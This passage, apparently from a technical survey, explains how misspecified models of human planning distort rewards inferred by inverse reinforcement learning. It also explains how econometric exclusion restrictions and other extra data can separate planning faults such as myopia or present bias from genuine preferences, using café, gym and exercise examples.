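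In both cases, a single wrong assumption about what the person knows or remembers leads the observer to infer a completely wrong reward. Other errors do no harm. If a person hesitates on the pavement but usually picks the café they like best, an observer with a crude model of hesitation can still learn which café they prefer.

### Errors that leave the best plan unchanged

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Let g be the demonstrator's real planner and f the planner that the observer assumes. If the true reward is R*, the observer ends up with a reward R_h that satisfies

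$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

Skalse and Abate judge R_h by two standards. The weaker one requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard if, in every state, the real planner gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. Suppose three cafés are worth 3, 1 and 0 to a walker, who visits them on 60%, 15% and 25% of days. At β = 1, the observer infers that the first café is worth ln(60/15), or about 1.4, more than the second and ln(60/25), or about 0.9, more than the third. The observer identifies the favourite correctly but ranks the other two in the wrong order. If the favourite closes, an assistant that relies on these estimates will recommend the worst café.

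The stronger standard requires that the demonstrator really be Boltzmann-rational and that the observer be wrong only about β, since a wrong β just rescales the reward. An observer who assumes perfect planning takes whatever the demonstrator does to be the best thing to do, so this model tolerates no misspecification under either standard, as Skalse and Abate prove.

The walker who never looks past the first corner fails even the weaker condition, because their most likely choice isn't their best one. The frequency of mistakes therefore matters less than their direction. A person can err on four days in ten without misleading the observer if the best option is still their most common choice, but a slight bias can do more damage if it makes a worse option the most common.

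### Small errors with large effects

A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can also break both standards. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that if these were only slightly wrong, the inferred reward would at least rank policies similarly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards after removing differences that can't affect the ranking of policies and rescaling both rewards to the same length. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite one. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, no bound below 0.5 on this distance can be guaranteed, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the two rewards.

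The cause is the bonus, described earlier, that a reward can add on arriving in a state and subtract on leaving. The two amounts cancel only at one discount factor. Suppose the bonus at some café is 1,000, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91. The amounts then differ by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 at every step that ends at the café, which is more than the reward for any coffee in these examples. An observer who kept rewards within sensible limits would never infer such a bonus. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might help, but the restricted set has to include the true reward.

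They also prove that for any continuous planner model, including the Boltzmann formula, a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For example, one walker might pick the far café 50.1% of the time and another 49.9% of the time. The two behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. If neither cares much about lunch, confusing them does almost no harm, and the distance measure exaggerates the harm by rescaling their rewards. The confusion matters if they care a great deal but are very error-prone.

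Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, obtained a similar result another way. They compare the real and assumed policies by their KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the actions the demonstrator takes, and is zero when the policies agree. They prove that, for any assumed planner and any set of recorded actions in a world with continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed planner and for whom each recorded action is the single most probable one, but whose reward is inferred badly. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

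In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. They prefer low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. But θ is actually near 0, and people with such a low θ greatly overrate a tiny interval around 1, which makes numbers there a billion times more likely than they should be. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.006.

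With those numbers, though, the person would land in the interval only about once in 3,400 choices, so the observer would be very unlikely to see it. Hong and colleagues built the bias around the recorded actions, and they consider anything like this unlikely in practice.

### When a better model gives a better reward

The other half of their result is a limit on the error. If the data pick out a single reward parameter θ*, and the observer infers θ̃, then under one further condition

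$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where π* is the real policy and π̃ the assumed one, both for the true reward. The condition, strong log-concavity, is that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, forms a dome with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, once an increase in θ has made an action less popular, a further increase can't make it popular again.

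Ordinary planning can violate this. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Even where the condition holds, the limit can be too loose to help. Suppose the far café is worth 2 more than the near one, and the observer knows only that the difference lies between −3 and 3. The observer assumes β = 1, under which the walker would choose the far café 88% of the time, but the walker's β is 0.42 and they choose it 70% of the time. The observer therefore infers a difference of 0.85, an error of 1.15. Here c is about 0.03, so the formula allows an error of up to 2.7, enough to reverse the inferred preference. Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence for a demonstrator who misjudges the transition probabilities. In their gridworlds, with five actions, a top reward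 of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, that bound is 75,000 times the misjudgement.

The practical case for optimism therefore comes from their experiments. In three gridworlds, the observer had to infer the value of a distant goal. That goal was worth 3, and a closer stopping place was worth 1. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

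Hong and colleagues then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the demonstrator. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. For the observer's model of the demonstrator, they mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. As the imitation policy's share of the mix rose, the error in the pad's estimated position fell, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible estimate.

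Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure, since two rewards can be very close by it and still rank policies in opposite orders. They also point out that real data rarely identify a single reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often log-concavity holds. These are fair criticisms of the theorem as a general guarantee. But each of the experiments had only one unknown number on a known scale, so the reward couldn't contain enormous bonuses that cancel out. The two results therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A slightly wrong model of the planner is dangerous if the reward could be almost anything, but much less so if the observer already knows the reward's form and only has to estimate a few values.

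### Biases that reveal preferences

A noisy planner can reveal more about what they want than a perfect one. A perfect planner goes to the better of two cafés whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A noisy, Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 goes there 52% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second, so their choices also show how strong the preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this type, a perfect planner's policy contains no information about which of the possible rewards is true, while a Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it exactly.

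They tested other biases in 20 small random worlds with 64 possible rewards, where the observer knew the demonstrator's planner exactly. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which it revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did, and optimism did best. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones, so biased demonstrators aren't more informative in general.

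A driving simulation shows where the extra information comes from. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Two inference methods, both with the correct planning horizon, gave these results:

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained, out of 1.39 | Cosine similarity to true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
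| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about that reward. Short-sighted drivers also merged, except those who cared a lot about speed, who left the road to overtake.

The observer gets this benefit only by modelling the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality, the damage was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. A roughly correct model often avoided much of this damage. Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength frequently did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality, as did observers who mistook a low discount factor for a cut-off horizon, or the reverse.

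Some of the damage in the random worlds may have come from setting the Boltzmann observer's β to 10, which assigns almost no probability to serious mistakes. A lower β might have avoided part of the loss without modelling the bias.

### Fitting only the noise level

Suppose a person once picks an option worth 2 less than the alternative. Under the true reward, that choice has a probability of about 2 in a billion at β = 10, 12% at β = 1, and 45% at β = 0.1. So an observer who sets β too high will discard the true reward after one mistake, while setting it too low mostly makes learning slower. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* and recommend erring on the low side.

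They also propose measuring β. In their simulations, the unknown reward assigned a value to each of four tile colours on a 10 × 10 grid. The demonstrator first gave five responses for each of four rewards that the observer knew. The observer chose the β that made these 20 responses most probable, then used five more responses to infer the unknown reward. By comparison, Shah and colleagues needed thousands of tasks with known rewards to train their planner.

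The observer fits a separate β for each kind of feedback, because people may be good at one and poor at another. Ghosal and colleagues studied demonstrations, choices between two routes, and decisions about when to stop a robot.

They report regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is no better than random behaviour. For demonstrators who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the best moment of a route, regret was 0.37 (±0.12) with β fixed at 1. Fitting β reduced it to 0.11 (±0.08), and an exact model of both biases gave 0.05 (±0.10). In this test, fitting one number achieved most of the reduction in regret that came from modelling the biases exactly.

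Estimating β from calibration tasks didn't help with optimistic demonstrators, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β varied from reward to reward. For short-sighted demonstrators, the best-fitting β was similar for every reward, so the calibrated value remained useful. Even a stable β and a close fit weren't always enough to identify the reward. When short-sightedness was extreme, the Boltzmann formula described the behaviour well, but nearly every reward explained it equally well.

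Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β is harmless, but they allowed unlimited data and rewards of any size, so a wrong β only rescales the reward. Ghosal and colleagues got a different result because they fixed the overall size of the reward and used five responses, so a wrong β gave the observer too much or too little confidence in each response.

Knowing β for each kind of feedback also helps an observer decide which kind to ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than choices between two routes when people were reliable, but less informative when they were error-prone. An error-prone demonstrator can go wrong in many uninformative ways, whereas a choice between two well-chosen routes has only two possible answers, and either one is useful to the observer.

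Seven people then took part in a study in which the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved inference from their demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly, but helped a lot when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. The researchers had assigned the rewards that participants were pursuing, so they could use the tasks for calibration. An observer of everyday behaviour has no such tasks unless people agree to do some.

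### Mistakes that repeat

A lower β still can't account for a mistake that a person keeps repeating. The distribution over whole policies by Laidlaw and Dragan can, and its formula is

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network receives the current state and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward, while a second network helps keep them varied. An observer can then watch a person and work out which of these policies fit the person's behaviour.

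Laidlaw and Dragan compared their model with imitation learning on recorded games of Overcooked between real people, in three kitchens. The usual Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan's model needed no data from human play before the game it was predicting, which lasted less than three minutes, but it needed to know the game's reward.

Assistants trained with these varied simulated partners cooperated better than those trained with Boltzmann-rational ones. Giving the assistants a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from practising with varied partners, though Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that assistants with memory may be harder to train.

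They expect better predictions of behaviour to lead to better inferred rewards, arguing that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't infer the correct reward when it isn't. The gridworld results from Shah and colleagues are a counterexample, since the exact planner made the worst predictions but still recovered the best rewards from noise-free demonstrators.

The formula also has a limit that wouldn't show up in Overcooked. Imagine twenty unconnected streets, each with a near café worth 1 and a far one worth 3. Total reward is the sum over streets, so the formula treats the choices as independent. If a walker stops at the near café on all twenty, an observer with β = 1 will favour the swapped values by e^40 to 1. For twenty near visits on a single street, the odds stayed at about 7 to 1. The model can therefore handle a bad habit on one street, but not a short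 planning horizon, which affects every street.

### Combining people of unequal skill

When several people want the same thing, an observer can compare them, as Beliaev and Pedarsani do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025). In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) describe such methods as estimating each demonstrator's expertise or noise level to account for differences in quality. The observer can then rely more on the skilled people than on the careless ones.

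This works if skilled people are also the most consistent. Suppose two colleagues would both prefer the far café. The first goes there on 19 days out of 20, but the second has never heard of it and goes to the near one on all 20. If the observer fits a separate β to each person and a shared preference to both, the fit favours the near café by about 53 to 1, because the second colleague never varies and so looks like the greater expert. If a third person behaves like the first, the odds become about 370 to 1 for the far café. The method can therefore go wrong when a bias is common, or when the biased people are more consistent than the others.

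Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues object that fitting by probability tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. They replace the noise level with a limit ε_k on how much reward demonstrator k loses by planning badly, and keep every reward R for which

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

In the two-café example, if the observer knows that a colleague who always goes to the far café loses nothing by it, the far café must be at least as good as the near one. If the observer also knows that a colleague who always goes to the near café loses at most 2, the far café can be better by no more than 2. Further visits don't change either limit, so repeating a mistake doesn't make it stronger evidence. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards.

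The limits also serve as a normative assumption, because tight enough limits rule out the opposite reward. Somebody who plans nearly perfectly for what they want loses nearly as much as possible under the opposite reward. However, a reward that is the same everywhere always satisfies the limits, since nobody can lose anything under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore select, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy.

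The experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and 100 recorded routes from each simulated demonstrator. The error was how much an optimal route would lose under the inferred reward. When each demonstrator knew a different single shortcut, going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard model with Boltzmann-like noise barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, the error fell from 0.428 to 0.002, and the standard model's error fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

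In a second test, a small language model learned a scoring rule from five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the rule preferred a perfect answer to a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. The standard model averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

In the grid test, the standard model used the same β for everybody. The results therefore show the harm from ignoring differences in skill, but not how a method that estimates skill would compare. The new method also had the advantage of its limits, which somebody has to supply. They must be strict enough to narrow down the possible rewards without excluding the true one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. If that means checking how well the reward predicts behaviour, the check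 could easily favour the wrong reward.

### Choosing an assumption

Observers can often judge whether mistakes are large and whether they point in one direction before they choose a method. For example, people using an awkward control will probably miss on both sides, while people who don't know about a shortcut will all miss it in the same way. Each assumption suits different circumstances:

| Assumption | Reasonable when | Main risk |
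|---|---|---|
| Optimal planning | People nearly always end up with what they want most | Every slip looks like a preference |
| Boltzmann with fixed β | The best action is still the likeliest, and data are plentiful | Too much confidence if β is too high |
| Boltzmann with fitted β | People can do a few tasks with known goals | A bias that keeps favouring the same wrong option |
| Distribution over policies | A person repeats a mistake in one place | The same mistake in many places |
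| Separate skill for each person | The most consistent people are right | A fixed habit looks like expertise |
| Limit on each person's loss | Someone can estimate how much each person loses | Limits that exclude the true reward |
| Model of a particular bias | The observer knows roughly what kind of bias it is | The wrong kind of bias |

A large planning error may not matter if it doesn't change the outcome, which was probably often the case in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds. In the driving simulation, the reward inferred from drivers who planned 7 steps ahead had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward, but pursuing it still gave a normalised return of 0.856.

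With little data, a simple model with a low β is usually the safer choice, because a few observations can't support a detailed account of how someone plans. More data of the same kind will reduce random error, but it will also make an observer with the wrong model more certain of the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans add that large datasets often leave out information needed to infer what someone wants. Online records may show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam or job the student was working towards. An observer who assumes near-optimal behaviour could conclude from millions of such records that students love reading notes.

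An observer should be most careful if the reward will be used in a new environment. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard planner models guarantees the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change, even if the model of the demonstrator was correct. Hong and colleagues note that some environments magnify small errors in a reward, so nobody can put a limit on the loss in advance without knowing where the assistant will act. Assuming near-optimal behaviour may be good enough for an assistant that only recommends lunch on the same street, if the walker already knows every café there. But if the assistant will also plan the walker's meals in an unfamiliar city, it is worth finding out first whether they chose the near café for its coffee or had never looked further.

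## Which extra data or assumptions separate a planning fault from a preference?

Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 8 now and a guaranteed prize tomorrow. Someone who values the prize at 10 and counts tomorrow's rewards at 0.8 of today's would give this answer. So would a less patient person who values the prize at 16 and counts tomorrow's rewards at half of today's.

Now suppose the same person is also indifferent between 6.4 now and the prize in two days. If they discount exponentially, the extra day has cut the prize to 6.4/8 = 0.8 of its value, so the daily factor is 0.8 and the prize is worth 10. If they discount hyperbolically, the prize's value V and the discount strength k must satisfy

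$$\frac{V}{1+k} = 8, \qquad \frac{V}{1+2k} = 6.4$$

which gives k = 1/3 and a prize worth 10.67. A third delay tells the two forms apart. In place of the prize in three days, the exponential discounter would accept 5.12 now and the hyperbolic one 5.33.

But another common form of discounting passes all three tests. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by an extra factor b, called present bias, so a prize d days away is worth bγ^d V. (Economists usually write β for this factor, but β already stands for the noise level.) With γ = 0.8, a prize worth 10 and no present bias gives values of 8, 6.4 and 5.12 at delays of one, two and three days, and so does a prize worth 20 with b = 0.5. Longer delays don't help, because each extra day multiplies both predictions by another 0.8. The observer has to ask a question in which b drops out, such as how much the person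 would accept today in place of getting the prize today. The answer is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second.

All these calculations assume that the prize's value doesn't depend on when it arrives. Without that assumption, a daily factor of 0.5 fits the exponential discounter's three answers if the prize is worth 16 tomorrow, 25.6 in two days and about 41 in three. That increase would be odd for a chocolate bar, but less odd for a cake if the person has guests coming on the third day.

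### Patience and taste in everyday choices

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions such as when to retire or how long to stay in education. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't determine the discount factor in these models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that if the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random part of people's payoffs, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices. This is true for any discount factor the observer picks, so the observer can't tell from the choices alone which one is right.

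Take someone who decides each evening whether to exercise or rest. Let resting be worth 0, let u be how much they enjoy exercise, and let Δ be how much it adds to the value of their future. With the usual Boltzmann noise at β = 1, the probability p of exercising satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u + \gamma\Delta$$

The observer can sometimes work out Δ from later choices. In the last period, being able to choose between resting and exercising is worth −ln(probability of resting). If a fit person then rests 7% of the time and an unfit person 50%, being fit is worth 2.66 − 0.69, or about 2.

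Suppose Δ is 2 and the person exercises 73% of the time, which makes the left-hand side 1. They may enjoy exercise (u = 1) and ignore the future (γ = 0). They may be neutral about it (u = 0) and care somewhat about the future (γ = 0.5). Or they may dislike it (u = −0.8) and do it for the benefits (γ = 0.9). Magnac and Thesmar credit Charles Manski with the general point that a person who never looks ahead can always explain the choices of one who does. The person who never looks ahead is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner. But the economists' result holds with far less freedom in the planner than the impossibility theorem allows, because the observer already knows everything about the planner except γ.

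Researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95, according to *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018). The alternative is to find something that changes a person's future and assume that it doesn't change what they get today. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction.

For example, an insurer announces that from next year it will pay fit customers for every workout. This raises Δ from 2 to 4, and the person now exercises 88% of the time, so the left-hand side rises from 1 to 2. If the announcement didn't change how much they enjoy exercise, γ must be 1/2 and u must be 0. If they had kept exercising 73% of the time, γ would be 0. Both values of γ depend on the assumption that u stayed the same. If the announcement had also made exercise feel more worthwhile and raised u by 0.4, the correct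 γ for the rise to 88% would be 0.3.

Abbring and Daljord describe two real cases. In the first, drivers who collect points at petrol stations buy more often as they get closer to a reward. If the points don't affect what a tank of petrol is worth to them, the increase shows how much they discount the reward. The second is an American drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of extra costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Patients who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, while those who planned ahead would cut back sooner. This test assumes that a given drug is worth the same to a patient at either level of spending. Such an assumption looks safer for petrol than for medicine, since patients who have already spent a lot may well be sicker.

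### One restriction can leave several answers

Abbring and Daljord proved that one exclusion restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a finite list of possible values, if values very close to 1 are set aside. The exercise example gave a single value because Δ was a fixed number. Over a longer horizon, Δ depends on γ because it includes consequences that are further away. An impatient person who sees a large change can then react exactly as much as a patient person who sees a small one. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. After five periods, the first leaves less than 1% of a reward's value and the second leaves 77%.

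Some problems have only one solution for γ. One example comes from Rust's best-known study, which followed Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided when to replace their engines. A new engine sets the mileage back to zero, so what happens after a replacement doesn't depend on what came before, and the equation for γ is linear. But a believable restriction can still be hard to find. Here the observer would have to assume that a bus costs the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves call questionable.

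They also give an invented example about work experience. Novices and learners both get a payoff of −0.5 from working, and seasoned workers get 0.5. Novices work 44% of the time, learners 56% and seasoned workers 71%. An observer who knows that novices and learners get the same payoff from working can attribute the difference in how often they work to future payoffs, because learners are one step from the better payoff and can lose experience if they stop. Only a discount factor of 0.80 produces a difference of this size. Without knowing that the two payoffs are equal, the observer could equally conclude that learners enjoy work more.

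We can't infer patience from other choices. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free has no reason to think ahead, so it takes the option that pays more today, regardless of its discount factor.

An exclusion restriction is partly testable. If no discount factor between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation, the restriction or some other part of the model is wrong. But the equation often has a solution even when the restriction is false, and then the choices don't reveal the error. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) replaces exclusion restrictions with assumptions about the shape of the payoff function, taken from economic theory. These may be easier to defend when no exclusion restriction is credible, but they are still assumptions about what people want.

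### A proof that didn't work

Present bias adds a second unknown to the discount function, and naivety about that bias adds a third. Fang and Wang (2008), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, tried to estimate all three from women's decisions about whether to get a mammogram. Their preliminary results showed both present bias and naivety. In the version published in 2015, they claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model can generate determines all the unknowns, and other economists often cited this claim.

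Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's proof fails. Fang and Wang had more equations than unknowns, and argued that for almost all conceivable data, no values of the unknowns satisfy every equation. The true values generated the data, so they must satisfy every equation. Fang and Wang concluded that no other values could.

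The theorem covers "almost all" data, but the data that the model can actually generate are so rare among all conceivable data that they fall entirely within the exceptions. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with a model in which three measurements each equal a₁ + a₂. Nearly every set of three numbers, such as 5, 6 and 8, fits no values of a₁ and a₂. The model can only generate sets like 5, 5 and 5, which fit a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 4 as well as a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. Fang and Wang's reasoning would imply that the data determine a₁ and a₂, which they never do.

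This makes the published result empty, but it doesn't show that present bias is impossible to measure. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, took a different approach and studied sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias. They showed that with two exclusion restrictions, and barring some special cases, only a finite number of pairs of b and γ fit the choices, each with exactly one set of payoffs.

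In their three-period example, the person in period 2 weighs period 3 by bγ, so an observer can infer only that product from the person's choices in that period. In period 1, the person weighs period 2 by bγ and period 3 by bγ², and knows that in period 2 they will weigh period 3 differently. The period 1 choices let the observer separate γ from b. Two periods of data cannot, however many people the observer watches.

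It is hard to estimate b and γ separately from real data. If b = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the weights on the next two periods are 0.72 and 0.648. If b = 0.75 and γ = 0.96, they are 0.72 and 0.691. The observer has to detect the difference between 0.648 and 0.691 in people's noisy choices. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product bγ precisely, but not b and γ individually. They report the same difficulty with household purchases of margarine, although the published version omits those estimates because the authors no longer have access to the data.

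One suggestion is to look more directly for preference reversals. In a classic example by Richard Thaler, people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Even this isn't conclusive, since someone who is hungry today may value today's apple more. Better evidence might come from people who restrict their own future choices for no immediate benefit, for example by locking up their savings or taking a detour to avoid a donut shop. But naive people, who don't foresee that they will be tempted, see no need for such restrictions, so this evidence misses the people whose plans fail most often.

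Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao (2023), in *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, cover naive people as well as sophisticated ones. They use decisions in which one option ends the process, and they assume that payoffs don't change over time. Unlike most earlier methods, theirs doesn't require the observer to fix the payoff of a reference action.

Even a precise estimate of a discount factor doesn't show whether it reflects a preference or a planning fault. An earlier study of the margarine data, which assumed standard exponential discounting, estimated a weekly factor of 0.41. At that rate a reward four weeks away keeps less than 3% of its value, and someone who discounted everything this steeply would never save for a holiday. The estimate more likely reflects how little shoppers think about next month's margarine prices. An assistant that mistook it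 for their general patience would give them bad financial advice.

### When the planner is known exactly

Skalse and Abate proved that these difficulties remain for people who don't discount exponentially, even if the observer knows the whole planner, including the form and strength of the discounting and the level of noise.

In their gym example, a naive person with k = 1 joins and then usually goes home. The same behaviour fits somebody quite different, who likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it:

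| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from the later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Joining compared with staying at home, as it looks at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising compared with going home, as it looks at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan for a patient person (γ = 0.9) | Join and exercise, worth 8.9 | Join and never exercise, worth 1 |

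At β = 1, both people join 73% of the time and, once they have joined, exercise 27% of the time, so you couldn't tell them apart even after years of watching. But an assistant planning on a patient person's behalf should book training sessions for the first and leave the second alone.

Skalse and Abate prove in general that an observer can add any amount to the value of a state and still fit a naive person's behaviour, provided that every action available there gains equally and the rewards on the way to that state are adjusted to compensate. The benefit in the gym example arrives in a state with only one available action, so its value can fall from 30 to 0 without changing any choice. Skalse and Abate also prove the corresponding result for sophisticated people. The observer has the same freedom with an exponential discounter, who, unlike a hyperbolic one, has a constant discount factor.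 As long as the assistant uses that factor, the freedom does no harm, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour recommend the same plans.

Skalse and Abate conclude that behaviour alone doesn't reveal enough to choose the right policy for such people. Their strongest result covers nearly every environment in which the process is certain to end. For any reward, and for every γ except the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies. That other reward need not be plausible, so an observer with good prior knowledge of what people want may be able to rule it out. That would be hard in the gym example, since plenty of people like the idea of being a member.

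The first person joined intending to exercise, and the second never intended to. An observer could tell them apart by asking each of them, on the day they joined, whether they intended to exercise, or by watching them in a second environment, such as one that offered the health benefit without the exercise.

### What each remedy rules out

Several of the methods described earlier use extra data or assumptions to separate a planning fault from a preference. A useful first check is whether these rule out the reversed reward, because an assistant acting on that reward would do the most damage.

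| Extra data or assumption | Is the reversed reward excluded? | What else it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks with known rewards, same planner throughout | Yes | A planner that ignores the reward |
| The same planner in many environments | No | A separate rule for every map |
| Planning close to optimal | Yes | Large mistakes, including real ones |
| Several people with the same reward | No | A reward that copies one person's habits |
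| Statements as well as choices | Yes, if most statements are true | Desires that the person denies |

A single known reward is enough to tell whether the planner seeks or avoids reward, but the observer needs two tasks on the same map with different goals to rule out a planner that ignores the reward. Someone who fetches a parcel from the near café on Monday and from the far one on Tuesday is responding to the goal.

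However, setting the goal can remove the fault the observer is looking for. A walker asked to fetch a parcel from the far café learns that the café exists, so the observer can't tell from the errand what they knew before. The known reward may also be wrong, since a person in an experiment may care less about points than about going home early. And the observer has to apply the planner learned from the known tasks to the unknown ones, which Shah and colleagues consider reasonable only if the tasks are similar.

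More environments help once something else has settled the sign of the reward and the form of the planner, but they can't rule out the reversed reward on their own, as the free bus to the far café showed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward of a Boltzmann-like planner. The environments can differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors, as long as the difference stops any hidden bonus from cancelling out in both.

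Assuming that people plan close to optimally excludes the reversed reward, even if "close" is defined quite loosely. But when a preference and a planning fault both explain the behaviour, this assumption favours the preference. In the gym example, joining and going home is exactly optimal for a patient person who likes being a member. For one who wants to be fit, it is worth −1, which is less than never joining. An assistant that assumes near-optimal planning will therefore choose the second column of the table and never mention the gym again, even if the person wanted to get fit.

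Data from several people who share a reward also leaves the reward's sign open, because reversing the reward and all their planners together would explain the same behavior. But if two people act differently in the same situation, the data rules out the explanation that the reward is 1 for whatever a person did.

The observer has to model each person's planner separately. Suppose two people both value a prize at 10 and discount exponentially, one by a factor of 0.9 a day and the other by 0.5. The smallest amount they would accept now instead of the prize averages 7 if the prize comes tomorrow, 5.3 if it comes in two days and 4.27 if it comes in three. A single hyperbolic discounter with k of about 0.47 and a prize worth about 10.3 would accept 7, 5.3 and 4.26. An observer who pooled the two people's answers would therefore infer a tendency to reverse plans, although neither person has that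 tendency.

Statements are useful because people's words and actions often have different biases. A smoker probably discounts the future less when saying they want to quit than when lighting a cigarette. What stays the same across words and actions is more likely to be a preference than what changes. Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues (2014) used stated choices to jointly identify utility and discounting for purchases of durable goods. An observer who asks about hypothetical choices can also build in an exclusion restriction by changing next year's price while keeping today's fixed.

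The observer still has to decide whether to believe a person's words or their actions when the two conflict. The smoker might only be saying what a doctor wants to hear. Comparing words with actions also fails when both reflect the same mistake. A walker who has never heard of the far café will go to the near one every day and sincerely call it the best in the area.

Combining remedies can cover some of these gaps. The reward's sign has only two possible values, so one goal that the observer is sure of can determine it if the person plans the same way throughout. Observing the person in different environments can then narrow down the rest.

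Choices that require hardly any planning also help. An observer could put a cup of coffee from each café on the walker's desk. Choosing between the cups takes no foresight and no knowledge of the street, so the observer only has to assume that people can pick the drink they like better. If the walker prefers the far café's coffee, the observer can say where it came from and watch what happens at noon. If the walker now goes there, they probably hadn't known about the café. If they remember the conversation but keep going to the near café, they probably don't think the better coffee is worth three more minutes of walking.
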